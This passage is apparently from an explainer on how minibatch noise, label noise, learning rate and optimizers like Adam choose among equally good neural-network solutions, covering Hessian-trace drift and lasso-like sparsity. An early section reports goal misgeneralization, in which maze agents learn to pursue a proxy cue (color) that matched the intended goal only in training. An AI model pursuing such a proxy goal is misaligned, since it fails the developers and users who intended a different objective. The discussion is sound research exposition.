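# SGD noise, label noise and large learning rates as selectors among equally good solutions

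## What does it mean for many solutions to be equally good, and what could choose among them?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Most networks have more weights than the examples can determine, so many weight settings fit the same data equally well, and some give very different answers on new data. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), updates the weights using random samples of the data, in steps whose size a person chooses. Both the randomness and the step size can affect which of the equally good solutions training reaches.

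The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly a network with weights θ fits the training data. One can picture it as height in a landscape where every weight is a horizontal direction. The gradient ∇L(θ) points straight uphill, so training steps the opposite way. SGD estimates the gradient from a random batch of B examples and repeats the update

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L_batch(θₖ),

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, split the batch gradient into the gradient over all examples plus an error that averages to zero. That error is the minibatch noise. For small η its influence on the path grows with the ratio η/B. If every batch contains the whole training set the noise disappears, and what remains is full-batch gradient descent, which always follows the same path from the same starting weights.

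The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Sharpness summarizes the Hessian as one number, either its trace, which adds up the curvature over all directions, or its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. The loss rises faster around a sharp minimum than around a flat one.

### Why perfect fits form a surface

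Suppose the model f(x) = u·v·x, with weights u and v, has one training example, x = 1 with label 1. The squared-error loss is ½(uv − 1)², so every pair of weights with uv = 1 fits perfectly, such as (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1). These pairs lie along a curve because one equation in two weights leaves one direction free.

The same count works for real networks. Each fitted example imposes one equation on the weights, which normally removes one dimension, so D weights and n examples leave a surface of about D − n dimensions. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves this for smooth networks with squared-error loss, allowing for an arbitrarily small change to the data. The proof does not guarantee that a perfect fit exists, but Cooper also showed that one does for a class of networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples.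 *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) gives D − bn dimensions for networks with b outputs per example. A network with a million weights, ten outputs and ten thousand training examples would therefore have about 900,000 free directions.

Such a surface is a minimizer manifold. Cooper showed that the Hessian at each point on it has n positive eigenvalues and D − n zeros, so the loss curves upward in n directions and is flat in the others. In the two-weight model, the eigenvalues are u² + v² and 0, and both measures of sharpness equal u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). The loss is the same everywhere on the manifold and so gives no reason to prefer one point, but noise that keeps pushing the weights off the manifold might favor regions where sharpness is lower.

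The count holds only if the n examples constrain the weights in n independent directions, a requirement that Li, Wang and Arora (2021) state in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* A second copy of the same example adds no constraint. In practice, training rarely reaches a loss of exactly zero, so researchers usually treat all settings of the weights below some small loss as equally good minimizers.

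### Two cues that always agree

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a program that learns from rewards, to find its way through mazes to a yellow diagonal line. In every training maze, the agent could identify the goal by either its color or its shape. When the researchers then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not favor color over shape, because an agent that looked for lines would have earned just as much.

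Suppose a model predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where x₁ is the shape cue and x₂ is the color cue. In training, both cues always equal the label, so every example gives the same equation, β₁ + β₂ = 1, and more examples add no further constraint. The setting (1, 0) uses only shape, (0, 1) uses only color, and (½, ½) uses both, all with zero loss. If the cues have opposite signs after deployment, so that x₂ = −x₁, the prediction becomes (β₁ − β₂)x₁. Suppose shape still tracks the label (the core cue) and color no longer does (the spurious cue). Then (1, 0) predicts the correct label, (½, ½) predicts zero, and (0, 1) predicts the opposite label. The difference β₁ − β₂ determines which cue the model relies on, but the training loss does not depend on it.

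This matters for AI safety because a proxy can match the developer's intended goal throughout training, and the system may then learn to pursue the proxy competently. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralization. According to a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), it can happen even with correct feedback whenever the training environment is ambiguous between goals.

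A network may learn one cue more readily than another even when both predict the label equally well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents on objects in three colors and four shapes. Shape tended to guide the agents' later behavior more strongly than color, the reverse of the yellow-gem result. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least. So color does not seem to beat shape as a general rule, and a consistent preference in one experiment may be due more to the images and the network than to noise.

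### Three kinds of tie

Equally good solutions can stand in quite different relations to one another, and what noise can do depends on which relation holds.

A *symmetry tie* links weight settings that compute the same function on every possible input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalog the transformations that produce such ties in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights coming into such a unit by a positive number c and dividing the weights going out by c leaves the output unchanged. So does swapping two hidden units together with their connections. In the attention layers of a transformer, the design behind current language models, the query weights W_Q and key weights W_K affect the output only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so replacing them with W_Q g⁻¹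 and W_K gᵀ has no effect for any invertible matrix g. For an attention head with 64 key dimensions, this alone gives 64² = 4,096 directions in which the weights can move without changing the function.

Moving along a symmetry tie leaves a network's outputs unchanged, even where the cues disagree, so it cannot change which cue the network uses. It can change the sharpness, as the step from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) did. Huang and Deng note that naive sharpness is an unreliable guide to how well a network generalizes, because rescaling can make the same function look arbitrarily sharp.

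A *connected tie* links different functions by a path along which the training loss stays at its minimum. The line β₁ + β₂ = 1 is the simplest case. Moving along it from using shape alone to using color alone never worsens the fit to the training data, but behavior after deployment changes smoothly from right to wrong. Here, a slow, steady drift along the line could in principle determine which cue the model uses.

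A *separated tie* holds between families of solutions with a loss barrier between them. To measure the barrier between two networks A and B with similar loss, researchers average their weights in varying proportions and look for the worst point on the way. The definition in *BUMP* (2026), a paper on such interpolations, is

barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1−λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)).

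A basin is a region in which the loss stays low along these straight lines. Separate basins can occur in ordinary practice. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found them among text classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

Different families of functions turn up even in tiny networks. The XOR task asks for 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and for 0 otherwise. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained networks with two ReLU units on it from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions in two families, with different functions in each family. It is easy to write down two solutions that differ in this way. Both

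- ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

are correct on all four training inputs, but halfway between them, at (½, ½), the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 1. Each of the two also has infinitely many versions that differ only by rescaling, so symmetry ties sit inside each family.

A barrier is measured only along the straight line between two solutions, so it can appear even when both compute the same function. In the two-weight model, (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) compute the same function and are connected by a curve of perfect fits. But at the midpoint of the straight line between them, (2.125, 2.125), the product of the weights is about 4.5 and the loss is about 6.2. Researchers therefore try to remove symmetries, usually by reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's, before they take a barrier as a sign of different functions.

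Connected and separated ties can still overlap. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained some image classifiers on photographs with a small added box whose position gave away the label, and others on photographs without the box. The two groups of networks used different cues. Simple curved paths of low loss could join them, but straight ones could not, even after the units were reordered. The researchers also argue that with enough spare weights, some continuous low-loss path must always exist. A "separated" tie is therefore best understood as one where a barrier remains on the straight line between the solutions after allowing for symmetries. Another low-loss route may still exist, though training would not necessarily follow it.

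### What could break a tie

Shah and colleagues attribute the choice between two well-fitting solutions to the built-in leanings of the model and to random effects such as the initial weights. For SGD there are at least five candidates:

- the initial weights, which people normally draw at random;
- the order in which the examples arrive, which determines the minibatch noise;
- label noise, a fresh random disturbance of the labels at every step (labels that are wrong once and for all are a different matter, since they only change what the network has to fit);
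- dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step;
- the step size, which can matter even without any noise, because a long step can overshoot where a short one would settle.

None of these candidates can choose among equally good solutions in every model. In the two-cue model above, the update from any single example is proportional to the prediction error times the input, and the two inputs are equal. Each step therefore adds the same amount to β₁ as to β₂, so shuffling the examples, perturbing the labels or changing η cannot change β₁ − β₂. A run that begins at (0.3, −0.1) and converges must finish at (0.7, 0.3). Only two of the five candidates can affect the choice in this model. These are the initial weights, and dropout if it sometimes removes one cue and leaves the other. Label noise can affect the choice only in a model whose curvature varies along the set of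 perfect fits, as it does on the curve uv = 1.

Whether equally good solutions are connected or lie in separate basins also matters. Li and colleagues expect that SGD with a small learning rate η would need a number of steps exponential in 1/η to jump from one basin to another. A mechanism that selects among connected solutions may therefore be unable to select among separate basins in a realistic training run.

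### A random process need not have a random outcome

SGD can make random choices throughout a run and still produce similar networks each time, so its randomness does not make the solution a matter of luck, as people often conclude. The randomness of the outcome depends on how much the final networks differ when one repeats the run with new random choices.

Li and colleagues showed that with label noise, in the limit of small learning rates, the weights move steadily along the manifold of perfect fits toward a lower Hessian trace. They do so even though each step is random, the noise averages to zero, and the gradient almost vanishes near the manifold.

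The two-cue model trained with full-batch gradient descent is the opposite case. Training is deterministic, and the initial weights determine the final balance between the cues. If those weights are drawn at random, the final balance is random too.

Experiments that change only the seed measure the spread of outcomes but do not always reveal its source. Langosco and colleagues reported that their agents' behavior was consistent across several seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the yellow-line experiment in small mazes where training took about 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. Among the first 100, most again went to the yellow gem when the alternative was a red line. When the alternative was a green line, many went to the line and others to the gem. This is probably because a yellow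 object is bright in both the red and the green channel of the image, and an agent can learn to detect it through either. The cues that worked equally well in training were, at least in part, two color channels, which the experimenters' labels of "color" and "shape" had obscured. Agents' preferences between a red and a green line accounted for a little over half of the variation in how they chose between the red line and the gem, so the channel did not explain everything.

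The seed in these experiments set both the initial weights and the training mazes, so the spread cannot be attributed to either one alone. The spread was also uneven, and of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. An outcome that is predictable in nearly every run can still have rare exceptions that a handful of seeds would almost certainly miss. A predictable outcome may also be the wrong one. The original agents consistently went for color across seeds, which would be a failure if the designer wanted them to go for lines.

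## How does label noise move a network along a set of perfect fits?

Label noise averages to zero, but it moves the weights steadily toward lower sharpness (here, the trace of the Hessian) because part of its effect depends on the square of the noise, which has a positive average.

The two-weight model shows this exactly. If the label 1 receives noise ξ with variance σ², the error is ρ = uv − 1 − ξ, and one step changes the weights to

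u′ = u − ηvρ and v′ = v − ηuρ.

If one squares both and subtracts, the terms in η cancel and leave

u′² − v′² = (1 − η²ρ²)(u² − v²).

So each step normally multiplies the imbalance between the weights, u² − v², by a number slightly below 1, whatever the sign of the error ρ. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, used this identity to compare training with and without label noise. With clean labels and a small learning rate, ρ shrinks to zero and the imbalance stops changing. With label noise, ρ² continues to average about σ², so the imbalance keeps shrinking by a fraction of about η²σ² per step. At η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, it halves roughly every 28,000 steps.

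The product uv meanwhile stays close to 1. A run that reaches the curve of perfect fits at (2, ½) therefore slides along it toward (1, 1), where the imbalance is zero. Along the way, the trace u² + v² falls from 4.25 toward its minimum of 2. Hofmann's more precise rate near (1, 1), η²σ²/(1 − η), matched simulations with σ between 0.01 and 0.08. A single step still increases the imbalance when the error is unusually large, with η|ρ| above √2.

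The curve uv = 1 has a second branch, where both weights are negative, and a run that lands there drifts to (−1, −1) instead. This model's perfect fits differ only by a symmetry, so the drift doesn't change its predictions. Label noise can change a network's predictions on new inputs only if different functions on the manifold of perfect fits differ in sharpness.

### From jitter to drift

Larger networks don't have such a simple identity, but we can derive the same drift approximately by looking at the noise, then the jitter it causes, and then how that jitter changes the average gradient.

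Let fᵢ(θ) be the network's output on example i, and suppose the weights fit all n examples perfectly. If the label of example i receives noise ε, the gradient of its squared-error loss ½(fᵢ − yᵢ − ε)² is −ε∇fᵢ. Averaged over examples and noise, the covariance of this random gradient is

σ² · (1/n) Σᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ.

The Hessian H of the training loss contains the same average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, plus a term proportional to the training errors. At a perfect fit those errors are zero, so the covariance of the noise is exactly σ²H. Steeper directions therefore receive more noise. Flat directions, where H is zero, receive none, because label noise reaches the weights only through the outputs on the training examples, and those outputs do not change along the manifold. Without label noise, minibatch noise vanishes at a perfect fit because every example's gradient is zero.

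Now take one steep direction with curvature h, and let x be the distance from the manifold in that direction. Each step pulls x back by ηhx and adds a random kick of variance η²σ²h:

x′ = (1 − ηh)x + kick.

A process of this kind, with a pull toward a center and continual random kicks, is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. After roughly 1/(ηh) steps the pull and the kicks balance, and the variance of x settles at

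ησ²/(2 − ηh), or about ησ²/2 when η is small.

When η is small, the jitter is equally wide in every steep direction, whatever the curvature. A steeper direction has both a stronger pull and stronger kicks, and their effects on the width cancel. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), who first published the result on label noise in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, single out this equal width as the crucial point.

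The jitter alone favors no position on the manifold. But suppose the curvature changes with the position t along it, so that the loss nearby is about ½h(t)x². The slope of this loss in the direction of t is ½h′(t)x². It has the same sign on both sides of the manifold, so wherever the kicks have thrown the weights, the gradient also pushes them a little toward the part where h is smaller. Putting in the average value of x², ησ²/2, and multiplying by −η gives the average movement per step, −(η²σ²/4)h′(t). With many steep directions the contributions add up to the slope of the trace:

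average movement along the manifold per step = −(η²σ²/4) ∇ₜ tr H,

where ∇ₜ means the part of the gradient that lies along the manifold. If each batch has B examples with independent noise, σ² becomes σ²/B. Applied to the two-weight model, the formula gives the same rate for the imbalance as the exact calculation, η²σ² per step.

Because h′ is a third derivative of the loss, the drift does not appear in the usual quadratic approximation of a minimum. It is also much slower than ordinary training, which moves the weights by an amount proportional to η. A small steady push still accumulates along flat directions, where nothing opposes it, while in steep directions the pull back toward the manifold soon cancels it.

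When the trace is constant along the manifold, as in the linear two-cue model, the formula gives no drift. Blanc and colleagues note that ReLU networks with only one trainable layer show no such regularization, in theory or in experiments. If that layer is the output layer, this is because the output is linear in the trainable weights, so the curvature does not depend on them.

If some labels are noisier than others, the drift changes direction and need not lower the trace of the Hessian. The noise covariance is no longer proportional to the Hessian, and the jitter is wider in the directions that the noisy examples control. According to *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), SGD is biased toward minima where its gradient fluctuates least. With even label noise, the total fluctuation at a perfect fit is σ² tr H, so the least noisy minimum is also the flattest by this measure. In general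 the least noisy minimum need not be the flattest, and Huang and Deng warn against reading the result as a universal drift toward the flattest minimum.

### From a local result to a limit theorem

Blanc and colleagues proved that this push moves the weights in smooth networks of any width and depth, trained with squared-error loss and bounded label noise. Their implicit regularizer is the average of ‖∇fᵢ‖² over the training examples. At a perfect fit, this equals the Hessian trace up to a constant that depends on how the loss is defined. Their theorem covers runs that start within η^0.5 of a perfect fit. If the regularizer has a nonzero slope along the manifold there, then after η^−1.6 steps the run has almost certainly moved a distance of order η^0.4 from that fit, and the regularizer has fallen by a similar amount. If the slope is zero, the run stays within η^0.44 of that fit for the same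 number of steps.

The distance moved is speed multiplied by time, η² × η^−1.6 = η^0.4, which goes to zero as η does. The theorem establishes which way the weights start to move and at which points they can stay, but it cannot describe their path across the manifold. Moving a fixed distance takes about η^−2 steps, and by then an expansion of the loss around the starting point is no longer accurate.

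Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, got around this by moving the reference point. Over a short stretch, they showed, the weights follow ordinary gradient descent on a modified loss, apart from the jitter and a small error. They then chose a new reference point and repeated the argument. The modified loss is L + λR, with

λ = ησ²/B and R = −(1/2η) tr log(1 − (η/2)H).

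The logarithm comes from the exact width of the jitter. Since its variance in a direction of curvature h is λ/(2 − ηh), the push grows faster than in the small-step formula as ηh approaches 2. Expanded for a single eigenvalue h of the Hessian, R is

h/4 + ηh²/16 + η²h³/48 + …

For small η only the first term matters, and R becomes a quarter of the trace, which matches the drift formula. At larger η, R gives more weight to the high eigenvalues. The penalty on an eigenvalue h is about 39% larger than h/4 when ηh = 1, and about 2.6 times h/4 when ηh = 1.8. As the largest eigenvalue nears 2/η, its term dominates the sum, and R in effect penalizes only that eigenvalue. A larger learning rate therefore strengthens the regularization through λ, as a smaller batch would, but unlike a smaller batch it also shifts the emphasis from total curvature to the sharpest direction.

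The theorem requires smooth outputs with bounded gradients, a learning rate some fixed margin below the stability limit, and a loss that is not too flat near its minimum (a small gradient must imply a small loss). The run must also start close to a near-perfect fit. Under these conditions, SGD with label noise takes at most a polynomial number of steps to get within distance γ of a point where the gradient of L/λ + R has norm at most ε. Dividing the loss by λ matters because λR is so small that every perfect fit would otherwise count as nearly stationary, and the theorem would not distinguish between them.

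The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title may suggest. The theorem shows only that the run comes near a stationary point of the regularized loss at some step, and that point need not be the loss's lowest. A network could in principle settle at a local minimum of sharpness while much flatter solutions exist elsewhere on the same manifold.

Li and colleagues used a different method to derive the whole path. At every moment of training, they tracked Φ(θ), the point the network would reach from its current weights θ if the noise were switched off and the weights moved downhill in infinitely small steps. This downhill motion does not change Φ(θ), so following Φ(θ) rather than θ removes the fast part of the motion. On the manifold, the first derivative of Φ keeps only the part of each random step that lies along the manifold. The second derivative converts the variance of the remaining part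 into a drift.

They then measured time in units of η^−2 steps and let η go to zero. On this slow clock, the pull toward the manifold becomes infinitely strong. A 1991 theorem by Katzenberger covers random processes of this type and shows that they converge to a process that stays on the manifold. For a general kind of noise the limit has a random part and a drift. For label noise the random part disappears, because there is no noise along the manifold, and what remains is

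dY/dt = −(σ²/4) ∇ₜ tr H(Y),

the formula derived above, now valid for as many as a constant times η^−2 steps.

The theory assumes that the loss has three continuous derivatives and the manifold has two. The Hessian must have the same rank everywhere on the manifold, so that the only flat directions are those along it. Gradient flow from every point in a region around the manifold must lead to the manifold, and the limiting path must stay in that region. The limit is an approximation for ReLU networks, which aren't smooth at their kinks, and for real training, where the learning rate is small but doesn't vanish.

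The equation has no random term, so two runs that start from the same weights follow the same path along the manifold in this limit, even if they see different examples and different label noise. The jitter around the path shrinks like √η. Runs from different initial weights can begin at different points Φ(θ₀). Whether they end at different points depends on how many points on their part of the manifold have zero slope of the trace. In the two-weight model, each branch has one such point, and every run that lands on that branch ends there. For one class of sparse linear models, Li and colleagues proved that the path reaches the overall minimum of the regularizer from almost any start, which also lets label noise succeed there with far fewer examples than gradient descent from large initial weights. No comparable guarantee exists for general deep networks.

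Label noise settles on one solution because its random kicks have no component along the manifold. Other kinds of noise can favor low sharpness without settling. If the kicks were equally strong in all directions, the limiting motion would be a random walk on the manifold combined with a drift toward a lower product of the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues. In the two-weight model, this would still favor (1, 1), but the weights would never stop moving around it.

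### Does the function change?

The most important experiments are those in which the network's predictions changed. Blanc and colleagues fitted 12 points on a plane with two-layer ReLU networks. Without label noise, five random initializations gave five perfect fits that differed considerably from one another between the data points. With label noise, ten initializations all gave simple curves that ran almost straight from point to point. In single runs, the fitted curve's length ended at about 5.2 without label noise and about 4.3 with it, and the shortening came long after the training loss had approached zero. The network was therefore moving along a connected set of equally good fits, since its fit to the data hardly changed while the function between the data points did.

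A theorem in the same paper explains the direction. If a perfect fit switches between bending upward and downward more often than the points require, some tiny change in the weights lowers the regularizer while keeping the fit perfect. The proof has to treat the derivative of a ReLU at its kink as zero, so the general theorem for smooth networks does not strictly apply.

Their other experiment was to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. The model represents the matrix as UUᵀ, and training adjusts U, starting from the identity matrix. Training error quickly reached zero with or without label noise. The error on new measurements stayed large without the noise, but with it fell to zero over a time proportional to 1/η², as the theory predicts. The average regularizer for this model is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of U, which equals the sum of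 the singular values of UUᵀ. It depends only on the matrix, not on which U represents it, so here the drift acts directly on the function.

Damian and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a realistic image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They started from two solutions that classified every training image correctly but generalized poorly. The first came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The second came from making the network memorize random labels and then training it on the true ones, and had 48%. They continued training with a batch size of 256 and a 20% chance of changing each label at each step. Networks that started from the first solution reached the accuracy of ordinary minibatch SGD with a random initialization, and those that started from the second came within 1% of it. The Hessian trace fell as accuracy rose, and the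 effect was stronger at larger learning rates.

These median results over three seeds agree well with the theory, but the correlation between trace and accuracy does not show that the lower trace caused the better accuracy. The experiment also did not test whether each run stayed on one connected manifold, as the small-step theory assumes, or whether networks from the two starting points ended up using the same image features. Similar accuracy on ordinary test images would not settle either question.

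Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has no minimum at finite weights when a network classifies every example correctly, because the network can always lower the loss by becoming more confident. When labels are flipped at random, too much confidence raises the average loss. With two classes and a flip probability p, the average loss is lowest when the output for the correct class is log((1 − p)/p), or about 1.39 for p = 0.2. Perfect fits to this finite target can again form a manifold, and Damian and colleagues extended their theorem to this case.

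More recent work connects the drift to a change in how networks learn. In the so-called lazy regime, a wide network fits the data while its weights hardly leave their initial values, and it behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, proved that label noise drives such a network out of this regime. For a hidden unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, one step on an input x with error ρ changes ‖w‖² − a² by

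−η²ρ²((w·x)² − a²‖x‖²),

a many-dimensional version of the imbalance formula. As the outgoing weights start small, the first term dominates, and the incoming weights shrink until the unit has left the lazy regime. This takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(η²σ²), the same scale as the drift along the manifold, although the proof concerns a stretch of training that need not begin at a perfect fit.

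Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch for 160 epochs (passes through the data), with flip probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Test accuracy was around 1.5 percentage points higher than with plain SGD. This gain is far smaller than those Damian and colleagues obtained, presumably because plain SGD from a random start already finds a fairly good solution, leaving less room for improvement.

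### The optimizer changes what the drift lowers

Most people don't train large models with plain SGD, so it matters whether the result holds for other optimizers. The result changes little with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. Damian and colleagues found that momentum multiplies λ by 1/(1 − β), but that the regularizer is still the trace in the small-step limit. Momentum lengthens the effective step by the same factor, which is ten at the common setting β = 0.9. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023) analyzes SGD with momentum in the same limiting framework.

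Adam, a more popular optimizer, changes the regularizer itself. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step by the square root of this average, so weights with large gradients take smaller steps. At a perfect fit with label noise, the average squared gradient of weight j is σ²Hⱼⱼ, where Hⱼⱼ is the curvature along that weight alone. Adam therefore divides its step by σ√Hⱼⱼ. The jitter is no longer equally wide in all steep directions, and the push that it produces contains ∇Hⱼⱼ/√Hⱼⱼ in place of ∇Hⱼⱼ. Since ∇Hⱼⱼ/√Hⱼⱼ is twice the gradient of √Hⱼⱼ, the drift comes to rest where

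Σⱼ √Hⱼⱼ

has zero slope along the manifold. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, proved this for small learning rates over about η^−2 steps.

In the two-weight model, the new quantity is |u| + |v|, which also has its minimum at u = v = 1 on the positive branch, so Adam and SGD end at the same point. They end at different points when a model can distribute its curvature differently among its weights. Curvatures of 4 and 0 have the same sum as 2 and 2, but their square roots add up to 2 rather than 2.83. Adam is therefore biased toward concentrating curvature in a few weights, even where SGD has no such bias. Adam's bias depends on which quantities the designer made individual weights, because rotating the coordinates of weight space changes the sum of square roots but not the trace.

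The proof assumes that the running average of squared gradients changes slowly, at a rate proportional to η². It does not cover weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights that practitioners often combine with Adam. It also does not show whether Adam always reaches the lowest value of its regularizer, since it only characterizes the points where the drift can stop.

Li, Wen and Lyu compared the optimizers on two problems with label noise. In the first, a diagonal linear network had to recover 10,000 coefficients, of which only 50 were nonzero. Adam's test loss dropped suddenly toward zero at around 420 training examples, while SGD's declined gradually as the training set grew. They attribute Adam's advantage to the square root in its regularizer, but they also tested optimizers that replace the square root in Adam's division with another power λ, which changes the regularizer to Σⱼ Hⱼⱼ^(1−λ).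 Even small positive values of λ produced the same sudden recovery. With λ near zero, this regularizer is almost the trace, which SGD lowers, so the difference between the regularizers can hardly be the whole explanation.

The second problem was to recover a low-rank matrix with linear networks of two and five layers. Adam reached a lower sum of square roots than SGD but a higher trace. Its test error was also higher, although the training errors were similar. Each optimizer had moved toward flatter solutions by its own measure, but lowering the trace, as SGD does, was more useful on this task.

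## When does the drift lead to sparser solutions?

A linear model is sparse if most of its coefficients are zero, so it uses only a few input features. Label noise moves the weights toward flatter perfect fits, meaning those with a lower Hessian trace. Whether these fits are also sparse depends on how the model computes its coefficients from its weights. In one well-studied model, the flattest perfect fit is the solution of a standard method for finding sparse models.

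### From flatness to the lasso

A diagonal linear network predicts Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ, but training adjusts weights uⱼ and vⱼ, with βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². On example i, the output changes at rate 2xᵢⱼuⱼ with uⱼ and −2xᵢⱼvⱼ with vⱼ. At a perfect fit, the Hessian trace is the sum of the squares of these rates, averaged over the examples:

tr H = 4 Σⱼ hⱼ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²),

where hⱼ is the average of xᵢⱼ² over the training set. Many pairs of weights give the same βⱼ, since adding the same amount to uⱼ² and vⱼ² leaves the difference unchanged. In the flattest pair one of the two weights is zero, and then uⱼ² + vⱼ² = |βⱼ|. The flattest perfect fit is therefore the one with the smallest value of

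Σⱼ hⱼ|βⱼ|.

This is a weighted form of the penalty in the lasso, a statistical method that keeps the sum of absolute coefficients small. This penalty produces exact zeros because reducing a coefficient from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty as much as reducing it from 1.1 to 1. A squared penalty barely falls as a coefficient goes from 0.1 to 0, so small coefficients stay nonzero.

Suppose there is one training example, x = (1, 2), with label 2. The perfect fits satisfy β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, and the penalty is |β₁| + 4|β₂|, which is smallest at (2, 0). An unweighted lasso penalty would be smallest at (0, 1). Label noise therefore favors the feature with the smaller value, even though using it takes a larger coefficient. Changing the units of a feature can change which features the sparse solution uses.

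Near a perfect fit, label noise ε multiplies uⱼ by 1 + 2ηεxⱼ at each step. Repeated random multiplications shrink a weight's typical size, since a 10% increase followed by a 10% decrease leaves 99% of the original. Here the shrinkage is a fraction of about 2η²σ²hⱼ per step. The gradient of the loss counteracts this shrinkage for weights that the fit needs, while the others decay exponentially. At η = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and hⱼ = 1, an unneeded weight halves roughly every 14,000 steps.

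Even among diagonal networks, flatter solutions are not always sparser, because the link to the lasso depends on the squares in βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². If βⱼ = uⱼ³, the same calculation gives a trace of 9 Σⱼ hⱼ|βⱼ|^(4/3), and shrinking a coefficient again lowers the trace less and less as the coefficient nears zero. The flattest fit to the example above is then (1.6, 0.2), which uses both features. For βⱼ = uⱼᵖ the exponent is 2 − 2/p, which equals 1 only when p = 2.

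### Learning a sparse target from few examples

If the true function is sparse, a bias toward sparse solutions can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to find it. Li and colleagues considered random inputs and a target with d coefficients, only κ of which are nonzero. They proved that if the learning rate is small enough, on the order of κ ln d examples are enough for SGD with label noise to recover the target from almost any initial weights.

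Gradient descent needs on the order of d examples if it starts in the kernel (or lazy) regime, which in this model means very large initial weights. The learned coefficients then stay within the n-dimensional space that the training inputs span. A random space of that size captures on average only a fraction n/d of the target's squared length, so the expected test loss is at least (1 − n/d) times that squared length. With d = 10,000 and κ = 10, κ ln d is about 92, although the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it. With 1,000 examples, gradient descent would still miss on average at least 90% of the target's squared length.

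The gap would be much smaller if gradient descent started from very small weights, because it would then also tend toward solutions with a small sum of absolute coefficients. But training from such small weights is slow, since the gradient is zero when all the weights are zero. Both small initial weights and label noise can therefore lead to sparse solutions in this model, but with label noise the result is largely independent of the initial weights.

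An earlier proof in *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) needed about κ² examples, very strong label noise and a learning rate that changed in three stages. The paper also compared label noise with spherical Gaussian noise, which is equally strong in every direction of weight space. Even when all the true coefficients were zero, the weights did not settle into a stable distribution under Gaussian noise of any strength if there were at most a third as many examples as features. The perfect fits in this model extend to infinity, and Gaussian noise can carry the weights outward along them. Label noise cannot do this, and it also weakens as the weights shrink.

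The same contrast appeared in a real image classifier, VGG19, trained on CIFAR-100. When HaoChen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to large-batch training, accuracy improved by only about 2 percentage points, even at the best noise strength. Label noise improved it by about 15 points, matching small-batch training. The benefit of noise therefore depends on how its strength varies with direction and with the weights.

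A sparse solution can still use the wrong features. *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation* (Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion, 2022) shows when training with label noise recovers the right ones in a model with βⱼ = uⱼ². The analysis uses a continuous-time version of training and, unlike that of Li and colleagues, does not require the noise or the learning rate to go to zero.

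Let S be the set of features that the true solution uses. If training gives a small coefficient to some unused feature k, the coefficients in S must change to keep the fit perfect, which may lower their part of the penalty. The true solution wins if, for every such k, the added penalty is larger than the saving:

hₖ > Xₖᵀ X_S (X_Sᵀ X_S)⁻¹ h_S.

Here Xₖ is the column of values of feature k, X_S contains the columns of the features in S, and h_S lists their mean squares. The condition can fail when an unused feature is strongly correlated with the true ones. A different set of features then has a lower penalty. With one example and two positive features, the condition holds for whichever feature is smaller. It fails for both when the two features are equal, which is the case of two tied cues. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues exclude this case as pathological.

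### The same network without label noise

Minibatch noise also makes diagonal networks sparser, but only while the loss is above zero. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, modeled SGD in continuous time and compared it with gradient descent from the same initial weights, all of size α. With high probability, SGD ends where gradient descent would have ended if the weights for feature j had started at the smaller size

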